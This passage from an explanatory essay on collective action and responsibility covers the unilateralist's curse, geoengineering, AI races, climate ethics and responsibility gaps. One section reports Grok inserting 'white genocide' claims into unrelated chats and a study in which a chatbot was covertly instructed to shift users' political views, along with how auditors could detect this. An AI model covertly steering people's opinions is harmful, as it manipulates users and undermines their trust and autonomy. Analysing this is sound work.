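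Deference can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought that nobody should leak them. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among those colleagues, the papers would have stayed secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, adds that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest including outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg, in the imagined vote.

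The same formula applies to vetoes. If a beneficial step needs the consent of twenty countries, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. Requiring unanimity therefore protects against rash action, but makes needless obstruction as likely as rash action would be if each country could act alone. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions, although national interest explains some of these vetoes better than honest error does.

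In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist can send a promising malaria drug on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He places future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

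### The free driver

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere. It would be cheap compared with cutting emissions. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that are able to do it. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and lowers the temperature of the whole planet.

The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. Unlike a free rider, who does too little of something costly, that country does too much of something cheap, and the others cannot easily undo it. They might release gases that warm the planet again, but that could turn into an expensive contest.

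Suppose five countries want 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 degree of cooling. Without an agreement, the fifth country provides a full degree, which is too much for the other four. Weitzman proposed a vote that requires more than a simple majority. If a country loses three times as much from a degree too much as from a degree too little, a small increase is worthwhile only if more than 75% of countries want it. At zero cooling, four of the five countries (80%) want more. At 0.1 degrees, only three (60%) do, so the cooling should stop there.

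Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this problem would remain even if all five countries agreed on every scientific fact. A hot country and a cold one may need different temperatures, so sharing evidence would not help much. The countries would have to agree on which of them should accept a temperature that suits them less, and perhaps compensate those countries.

The low cost of geoengineering may also make it look easier than it is. Armstrong doubts that a single city would start a project of this size if the rest of the world objected, and powerful countries could threaten sanctions or worse. Small experiments are harder to prevent. In January 2023 Mexico announced a ban on them after an American company released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there without permission.

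### Publishing an AI model

If five companies have AI models that would be dangerous in public hands, any one of them can expose everyone to the danger by publishing its model's weights, even if the other four keep theirs private. A company that decides to wait can still publish later, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published.

The risk of a mistake therefore grows with the number of developers and over time. If five developers judge independently, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous release, the chance that at least one publishes is 23%. If they all reconsider independently every year, the chance reaches 54% after three years. In practice, a developer's judgment this year depends heavily on its judgment last year, so the risk would probably grow more slowly.

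The number of developers able to publish also grows. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. An agreement among today's leading companies would then no longer cover everyone who could release an equally dangerous model. It could still give governments and hospitals several years to prepare.

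The unilateralist's curse does not show that a particular release is harmful. Researchers can examine open-weight models, and people can use them without depending on a foreign company. If a similar model is already public, another one may add little danger, so the reason to consult others is stronger before the first release of a new capability than before later ones. The curse also does not account for commercial motives. A company that expects to profit from a release may go ahead even if it judges the danger correctly.

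### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy for almost anyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. His example is an atomic bomb that people could make from glass, metal and a battery. Such a bomb turned out to be impossible, but nobody knew that until scientists had studied the question. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls simple instructions for causing catastrophe "recipes for ruin".

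Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people would cause mass destruction even if it greatly harmed them too.

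He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, most of which match the patterns above. Type 1 includes easy bombs, where safety fails if even a few of the many people with the means choose to use them. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. Two nuclear powers would be in this position if whichever struck first could destroy the other's weapons, and both would need to hold back. Type 2b is a problem of total effort, in which many people each do a little damage, as in a much worse form of global warming.

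In a Type 0 case, a technology carries a hidden danger, so even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead with it by mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. If they had made an equally basic error about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, agreement between states would not have prevented the disaster.

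Bostrom considers milder responses, such as slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective technologies, or screening the people who work in certain laboratories. He thinks these can give the world more time but cannot cover every vulnerability. Protection against all of them would need extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance, which resembles Hobbes's argument for a sovereign. He imagines everyone wearing a device that uploads sound and video for AI systems to check, and estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

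When a single use of a weapon could kill billions, everyone's safety depends on every state preventing attacks. If 195 states each had an independent 99% chance of stopping every attack, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 14%. A state whose privacy protections kept it from stopping an attack would therefore endanger everyone else.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion, and that a bad ideology might never lose power if it captured a world government. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

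The case for permanent surveillance depends largely on how much warning people would get. If governments can recognize a dangerous technology before it spreads, they can control it and its materials, as they do with enriched uranium, without watching everyone all the time. Permanent surveillance is easier to justify if nobody could foresee the technology. But the less anyone knows about a technology, the less reason there is to think surveillance would stop it. Surveillance could also become a disaster itself, and a world authority strong enough to stop every attack would be very hard to remove.

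### Racing to build advanced AI

Mutual restraint is harder when the actors are also racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

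A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(e × n), or at full safety (s = 1) if that figure is above 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore lower s. A larger µ raises it, because skill then matters more to who wins and cutting safety gains less.

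The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2.

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than risk-taking does (a high µ). In that case, more teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took large risks.

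Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals merge their projects, build trust, or favour technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Their percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no regulator or customer punishes a reckless one. Teams would have less reason to take risks if the second to finish could still earn most of the profits. If precautions made an AI system more reliable and so easier to sell, some would pay for themselves.

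In newer work, such as the 2025 model of strategic preemption described earlier, racers still cut safety even though a disaster would strike them all. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races make other AI risks worse, because competition pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly. Mengesha draws on climate experiments in which people had to contribute enough between them to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies and governments are in a similar position, because they disagree about which capabilities would be too dangerous.

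Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. This can be compatible with the finding that information about teams' capabilities makes races more dangerous, because a company can reveal how it would respond to a stolen model or an AI-assisted attack without revealing how close it is to winning. Some plans would reveal both, for instance if a company promised to stop at a capability its rivals did not know it was near. Mengesha would allow the registry to restrict who sees the filings.

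## Harm made of many small contributions

Some harms that cross borders build up from many contributions that each look too small to matter. Car journeys warm the planet only in combination, for example, whereas a single careless laboratory can start a pandemic. Other harms are spread so thinly across so many people that few notice them. Both kinds are diffuse harms, and they are hard to prevent because the people involved often see little reason to change what they do.

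### Three kinds of diffuseness

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories with smokestacks so tall that the wind scatters their toxins over a huge area. A single molecule is harmless, and nobody breathes in more than one from any one factory, but many people breathe in enough from all the factories together to fall ill.

A single source can also harm many victims who each lose very little. If a bank overcharges ten million customers by one cent each, it takes $100,000, and hardly any customer will complain.

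Finally, the effects can be spread over time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) mentions a dose of radiation that kills someone many years later. There may be only one contributor and one victim, and the harm is as grave as any, but nobody can trace it to its cause.

Climate change is diffuse in three ways: billions of people contribute to it, nearly everyone feels some effect, and carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet for centuries. Some victims still lose a great deal. *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change* (Galvin and Harris, 2014) cites an estimate that Bangladesh would lose 10% of its habitable land if the sea rose by half a metre, and 20% if it rose by a metre.

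### The no-difference puzzle

Suppose a driver in Canada wonders whether to leave the car at home for the sake of people in Bangladesh. A short argument suggests there is no need:

1. Together, the contributions do serious harm.
2. No single contribution makes a noticeable difference to that harm.
3. An act that makes no difference is not wrong because of its consequences.
4. So no contributor acts wrongly because of the consequences.

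The conclusion is hard to accept because the main objection to burning fossil fuels is its consequences. Nefsky adds in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that the driver may have no climate-related reason to stay at home, let alone a duty.

Few people would dispute that the total harm from climate change is serious, but the seriousness of a harm is less obvious when every victim loses only a little. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) imagines a thousand people who each press a button that gives a separate group of a thousand victims a barely perceptible pain for eight hours. A million people are in pain, but none of them seriously. McMahan thinks this is much less wrong than torturing a thousand people, even if the pains add up to the same total. In his view, how wrong an act is depends partly on how badly off each victim ends up. A large total is therefore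 not enough to show that a diffuse harm is serious.

### Pains too small to notice

Parfit tested the rest of the argument with an imaginary case. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a noticeable difference to the victim's pain, but a thousand turns make it severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

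According to the puzzle's argument, the new method makes the torturers innocent. Parfit thought each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts as wrongly as before, and he gave two explanations.

One view is that a pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then adds about a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims, which amounts to one person's full agony. Anyone who denies that pain can worsen unnoticeably has to explain where the agony comes from. If no turn makes the pain any worse, it seems to follow that the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than at the start, which is absurd.

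The other explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither person changed the outcome, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. If this explanation is right, the third premise is false.

Parfit compared the two explanations by imagining that only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims already have natural pains equal to those caused by about 500 turns of a switch. He turns each switch once. He acts wrongly if unnoticeable harms count, but may not if what matters is belonging to a group that does harm, since he acts alone. In 1984 Parfit recommended the group explanation as the less controversial. In a later printing he preferred the explanation based on single acts, because he could not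 see why it should matter whether someone adds to harm done by other people or by nature. McMahan agrees that it makes no difference whether the other 999 pains come from fellow torturers or from insect bites. If so, a country cannot excuse its emissions by pointing out that the droughts they worsen also have natural causes.

### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan rejects the second premise, that no single contribution makes a difference, for another reason. Many contributions may do nothing, but one of them can push the total over a threshold and do a great deal. Suppose a chicken farm raises another 1,000 birds each time a supermarket sells 1,000. Most purchases have no effect, but one in every thousand causes 1,000 more birds to suffer. A shopper who cannot tell which purchase that will be should multiply the chance by the harm:

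1/1,000 × 1,000 units of harm = 1 expected unit of harm

The shopper's expected harm is therefore the same as if the farm raised one chicken for each customer. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a discussion of Kagan's argument, points out that the batch size cancels out. If the farm works in batches of N, the shopper has a 1/N chance of causing harm to N chickens, so the expected harm is 1/N × N, or one chicken.

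Parfit warned against ignoring very small chances. If each part of a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, then 100 reactors with 1,000 such parts each would produce a catastrophe about every ten days on average.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this reasoning often fails. Shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers have slack, so one purchase may have far less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting the farm. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is a hundredth of a unit. This reply works well for a shopper who knows that the purchase is nowhere near a threshold, but less well for shoppers in general. If a million fewer sales would lead to about a million fewer chickens, the average effect of a purchase must be about one chicken, and most shoppers have no reason to think their own effect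 is below average.

In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky objected that there may be no threshold to cross. In one of Kagan's examples, smoke harms nobody's health but darkens the sky. No single particle turns a bright sky gloomy, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Without a threshold, we can't calculate expected harm by multiplying the chance of crossing it by the harm that would result. Her objection is strongest for harms that increase gradually, such as gloom or discomfort. Kagan's argument applies better to deaths from climate change, because a person either drowns in a flood or does not.

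### A drive on a Sunday

In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to go for a Sunday drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He examined a series of moral principles and found none that showed it was. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river about to flood from heavy rain. He thought governments have the main duty to act, and citizens should press them to do so.

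In 2012 the philosopher and economist John Broome estimated very roughly that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country, about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, would take a total of more than six months of healthy life from other people. That is about five and a half hours per tonne. At that rate, a 40-kilometre drive that emits 10 kilograms would take away about three minutes of healthy life, and a billion such drives would take away about 6,000 years.

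In *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, Gesang discusses a similar calculation, which multiplies a person's share of total emissions by the total harm. The result is an average, which can be a poor guide to what one act changes. Parfit imagined four people whose combined weight is just enough to work a lift that saves 100 trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each person's share is 20 lives, but the fifth has saved nobody and could have rescued ten other people elsewhere. The average harm per tonne is a good estimate of the harm from a single drive only if harm rises roughly in proportion to emissions, or if nobody knows where the thresholds for harm lie.

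Nefsky discusses Budolfson's objection that, because so many other people emit, any threshold one drive crosses would otherwise be crossed a split second later. Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a split second may change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to spare people as to hurt them. She finds more promise in the possibility that emissions will peak and then decline, because one drive might then push the atmosphere over a threshold it would otherwise never have reached. She thinks this very unlikely, and doubts that the expected harm would outweigh the driver's pleasure. But the small chance alone does not settle the matter, because the harm could be very large.

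Nefsky also argues that calculations of expected harm cannot correctly separate wrongful emissions from acceptable ones. In her example, Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool and goes for a drive in her SUV most Sundays, while Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, rarely travels, and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. One trip by each of them could produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure. Both trips are then wrong if three minutes of somebody's healthy life outweighs an hour's enjoyment, and otherwise neither is. Nefsky concludes that the duty must be "imperfect", which means that it requires people to do their part but leaves them some choice about when and how.

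Broome doesn't weigh pleasure against harm in this way, because he thinks it is unjust to harm others for one's own benefit, even if the benefit exceeds the harm. On his view, both women should cut or offset their emissions. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, considers offsetting unreliable and would judge a person's way of life rather than each purchase.

Sinnott-Armstrong advises people to campaign for new laws, but as Nefsky notes, one more signature on a petition seems to make no more difference than one fewer drive. Parfit's calculation about voting could answer this objection. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans by an average of $50 each. The expected benefit of the vote is $100, which may well be worth the trip to the polling station.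 But anyone who defends political action in this way must also take small chances seriously when driving.

### Complicity

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. The firestorm would still have killed thousands with one fewer bomber, but each crew took part in the raid and shares responsibility for it. This does not strictly refute the puzzle's argument, because an act whose own consequences don't make it wrong can still be wrong as participation in a group's wrongdoing.

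The crews were carrying out a common plan, whereas drivers in Canada and Germany have none. Hormio extends the idea to people who belong to no organized group, such as consumers, and says they have only a "quasi-participatory" intention. She stresses that complicity does not always deserve blame. Kutz's examples include buying a table made of rainforest timber and being a citizen of a country that bombs others recklessly. The appropriate response may range from discomfort to guilt.

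Even an unorganized crowd may have duties once its members understand what they are doing. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, imagines ten strangers in a subway car holding straps that, without their knowledge, are slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. She argues that each should let go once they realize this, and that people should likewise cut the emissions they can avoid. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps, whose work Placani builds on, thinks people's main duty is to organize a collective response. The example gives Cripps some support, because a passenger who lets go in silence may help the victim less than one who shouts to the other nine. But a passenger can do both, and it would be odd to urge the others to let go while still holding on.

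### When the contributors are large

States and large firms can rarely claim that they make no difference. Galvin and Harris cite a study that attributes 63% of the warming observed before 2005 to seven countries. The United States accounted for about 20%, and China and Russia for about 8% each. The planet had warmed by roughly 0.7 degrees, so the American share was about 0.14 degrees.

The other 190 or so countries accounted for 37%, or about 0.2% each on average. A country with a 0.2% share of the world's roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year emits 80 million tonnes, which at Broome's rate destroys about 50,000 years of healthy life. The governments of these countries often say that their own emissions are negligible. They may still prefer to free ride on the efforts of others, but they cannot say that their emissions do no harm.

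Firms can be equally large contributors. The geographer Richard Heede traced nearly two-thirds of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. His figure includes emissions from fuel that customers burned, so the same tonne can appear in a company's total, a country's total and a driver's total. Each of the three could have prevented it, but adding their totals would count it three times.

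Large organizations also know more than individuals and decide what choices individuals have. Hormio argues that they therefore have a greater duty to inform themselves about climate change, and that companies owe further compensation if they spread false doubts about the science. Governments can affect millions of drivers at once. Galvin and Harris describe a 2009 European Union directive meant to steer member states towards cleaner fuels. Canada feared it would hurt exports of oil from its tar sands, and the United States took Canada's side. The European Commission proposed dropping the provisions that would have restricted such oil.

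### Covert persuasion by chatbots

AI could cause harm that is spread thinly across many people, for example by nudging the political opinions of millions. In May 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but they might have missed a subtler change in the chatbot's answers.

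Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 American voters. After the participants had used a specially built chatbot for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of those groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

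The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may be zero. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 points.

The covert version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. The mentions had little effect, since users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. Earlier experiments had tested open persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large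 Language Models* that models from four companies outperformed campaign advertisements. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees no evidence of such power outside experiments. One likely reason is that people seldom choose to have long political arguments with chatbots.

A small average shift could still decide a close vote. In 1995 Quebec voted to stay in Canada by 50.6% to 49.4%, a margin of 1.2 points. If 1% of voters had switched sides, the margin would have moved by 2 points, reversing the result. If only 30% of voters had used the chatbot, the same effect would have moved the margin by just 0.6 points, too little to change the result. At the top of the confidence interval, it would have moved by 2.2 points. As with Kagan's threshold, the nudges would make no difference to the result of most votes, but in a rare close one they could determine who governs or where a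 border lies.

Such calculations extrapolate far beyond the experiment. The chatbot argued against each participant's views, whereas a company seeking a particular result would push everyone in the same direction, and some people would already agree. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people hold firmer views. They also paid participants to use the chatbot often and added features that steered them towards economic topics. On the other hand, they only gave the chatbot instructions, while a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was growing, but eight weeks is too short to reveal the effect of several years of use. The participants also knew that they were in a study.

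### Few sources, many victims

A few companies run the most widely used chatbots, and a single hidden instruction from one of them could reach users in many countries. If the instruction were designed to sway voters, the harm to each might be tiny, and no voter could prove that the chatbot had changed their mind. But the company could stop all the harm from the instruction by removing it, whereas a driver who stays at home prevents almost no warming.

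A concentrated source is also easier to watch. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers change. An auditor in any country where the service is available could do this without the company's help, though getting a foreign company to change the instruction might be harder.

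Open-weight models could make the source of the harm diffuse as well. Thousands of operators could each run a copy with a different hidden instruction and few users, and an audit of the leading companies would find none of these copies.

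## Who is responsible when many people and systems contribute

When a harm has many contributors, people can agree that it was wrong and still disagree about who should answer for it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Senses of responsibility

Hormio's *Collective responsibility for climate change* separates causal, moral and legal responsibility. A hurricane can be causally responsible for flattening a town, but nobody can sensibly blame it. Officials who let the town's flood defences decay may be morally responsible for some of the deaths. Legal responsibility depends on what statutes and courts recognize. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product even if nobody there behaved badly, and an official may do serious wrong without breaking any law.

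In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues distinguish several senses of moral responsibility. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory. The director is accountable if she has to explain what happened, blameworthy if the escape was her fault, and liable if she owes the victims compensation. These senses are backward-looking because they concern harm already done. She also has a forward-looking obligation to stop the virus from spreading. Even if a saboteur released the virus and she deserves no blame, she still has to explain the escape and contain the virus.

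Obligations can arise for different reasons. Hormio draws on the philosopher Henry Shue's idea of a duty to clean up one's own mess, which comes from having caused it and may not involve blame. She also discusses the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, who thinks rich states should fund clean energy in poorer ones because they can afford to, regardless of their past emissions.

### When blame is fair

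Van de Poel and colleagues list five conditions that people commonly require before they blame someone for a harm:

- **Agency:** the person or organization can understand reasons and act on them.
- **Causal contribution:** what they did, or failed to do, helped to bring the harm about.
- **Knowledge:** they knew what might happen, or should have known.
- **Freedom:** they had a reasonable alternative.
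- **Wrongdoing:** they broke a moral or legal rule.

Each condition has a matching excuse, such as "I was miles away", "nobody told me" or "my boss would have fired me". In cases about technology, people argue most about the knowledge condition, because what someone should have known depends on how much checking others could fairly expect of them. For example, a manager who avoids reading safety reports cannot use ignorance of their contents as an excuse.

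### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected always holding the person at the top responsible, since a minister may have had no way of knowing what a junior official did. He also rejected blaming the government as a whole, because that treats the official who objected the same as the one who designed the policy.

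A ferry disaster shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. On 6 March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them had left for another post. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed that somebody had shut them. Managers ashore had dismissed requests for a warning light.

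Several of these people were at fault, but each fault looks small beside 193 deaths. The manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because English law then required at least one senior person to be individually guilty, and the court would not combine the failings of several people. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that a jury can consider how a company's senior managers organized its work.

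In other cases nobody seems to be at fault. Which of the five conditions fails depends on how the group caused the harm.

| Condition that fails | Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The harm comes from something that cannot answer for it | A crowd surges and crushes people at the front |
| Causal contribution | No single contribution seems to matter | Car journeys warm the planet |
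| Knowledge | Each person has only part of the evidence | One team knows that a valve leaks, another that the alarm is off |
| Freedom | Orders or competition rule out the safer choice | A firm would go bankrupt if it alone paid for filters |
| Wrongdoing | Everyone follows rules that are too weak in combination | Ten factories each discharge the permitted amount, and the river dies |

People in the same organization can also fail to meet different conditions. An engineer may know about a danger but have no power to stop the work, while her manager has that power but doesn't know about the danger. Together they meet every condition, but neither does alone.

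In one of their two definitions of the problem of many hands, van de Poel and colleagues call it a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility (*The Problem of Many Hands*, 2012). Whether a gap is problematic depends on why people want to assign responsibility. New Zealand, for instance, has compensated accident victims since 1974 without asking who was at fault. If the only aim is to help the injured, a gap in blame does little harm there. It matters more if the aim is to punish fairly or to prevent the next accident.

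Their 2015 book uses a stricter definition, in which the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any of its members. The engineer and her manager fit this definition well, because their company could have put the two pieces together. The ten factories fit less easily, because they have no common plan or management and it is unclear what group there is to blame. The 2012 definition, by contrast, applies if nobody has the job of adding up the discharges.

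The book narrows this difference by including collections of people who could reasonably be expected to organize. Hormio describes a similar argument from 1970, in which Virginia Held claimed that even an unorganized group can be responsible for failing to cooperate if any reasonable person would see what needed doing. That might cover ten factory owners who all know that the river is dying. It is harder to apply to millions of drivers, or to firms in several countries that don't know of one another. The 2012 definition is more useful for such cases because it directs attention to the missing job.

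### Organized irresponsibility

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that institutions routinely produce gaps in responsibility, which he called "organized irresponsibility" in a 1988 book. Modern states have large bodies of law, science and regulation for dealing with danger, yet often nobody is held responsible for the worst pollution. Beck blamed the rules about who has to prove harm, what counts as proof and which experts decide.

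In the Bavarian community of Altenstadt, dust containing lead and arsenic fell from the chimneys of a glass factory. Residents had rashes and headaches, and nobody doubted where the dust came from. The judge nevertheless offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. Three other glass factories nearby emitted the same pollutants, which counted in the defendant's favour. Under such rules, each additional polluter makes it harder to convict any of them.

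When industrial pollution makes children ill, everyone involved can give a correct account of their own part. The factory had a permit, and the regulator applied the official limits. The scientists who advised on those limits had tested one substance at a time, as the government had asked. The court cannot tell which chimney's emissions made a particular child ill.

Courts and parliaments have changed the rules of proof, although Beck's description can suggest that nothing will change. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California heard claims from women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made identical pills, and the women could not show which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, so a company with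 20% of sales would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award. Under a German law of 1990, courts presume that a plant caused a harm if it was capable of causing it, unless the operator kept to its permit. This exception means the Altenstadt defence is still partly available.

### Learning machines

In a 2004 article the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", a harm for which it seems someone should answer although nobody meets the conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

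1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so its makers and users cannot fully predict or control it.
3. They are therefore not responsible for some of what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So for some harms nobody is responsible.

An investigator can look for the faulty instruction in an ordinary program and ask who wrote it. A neural network has no such instruction, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Matthias thought society could avoid this gap in responsibility by giving up learning machines, but he did not consider that realistic.

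Many critics reject the first premise because people still choose to build and use such machines. Somebody who keeps a tiger in a garden cannot predict which visitor it will bite, but can predict that it may bite someone. Similarly, a developer can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. A defender of Matthias can answer that this makes the developer responsible for taking a risk, which may be less serious than the harm that followed. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the comparison no longer supports blame, and the harm may simply be an accident.

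Other critics look to organizations. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be an agent in its own right, because it has procedures for forming judgements and acting on them. A company can also know more than any one employee if it collects what its departments have learned. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but it does not settle who should bear the punishment, since a fine may fall on shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision.

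Lawmakers can also assign responsibility in advance. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. Such laws close a gap in liability without settling who is to blame. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company would need to rely on another law if an AI agent damaged its servers.

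Assigning responsibility to one person in advance can produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had failed to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

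Maximilian Kiener reaches the opposite conclusion to Matthias in *AI and Responsibility* (2025). He thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. His view fits the Uber case better than the idea of a responsibility gap does. It is less convincing when each person's contribution was innocent, because the number of people involved does not make any of them guilty.

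### Sharing the task of repair

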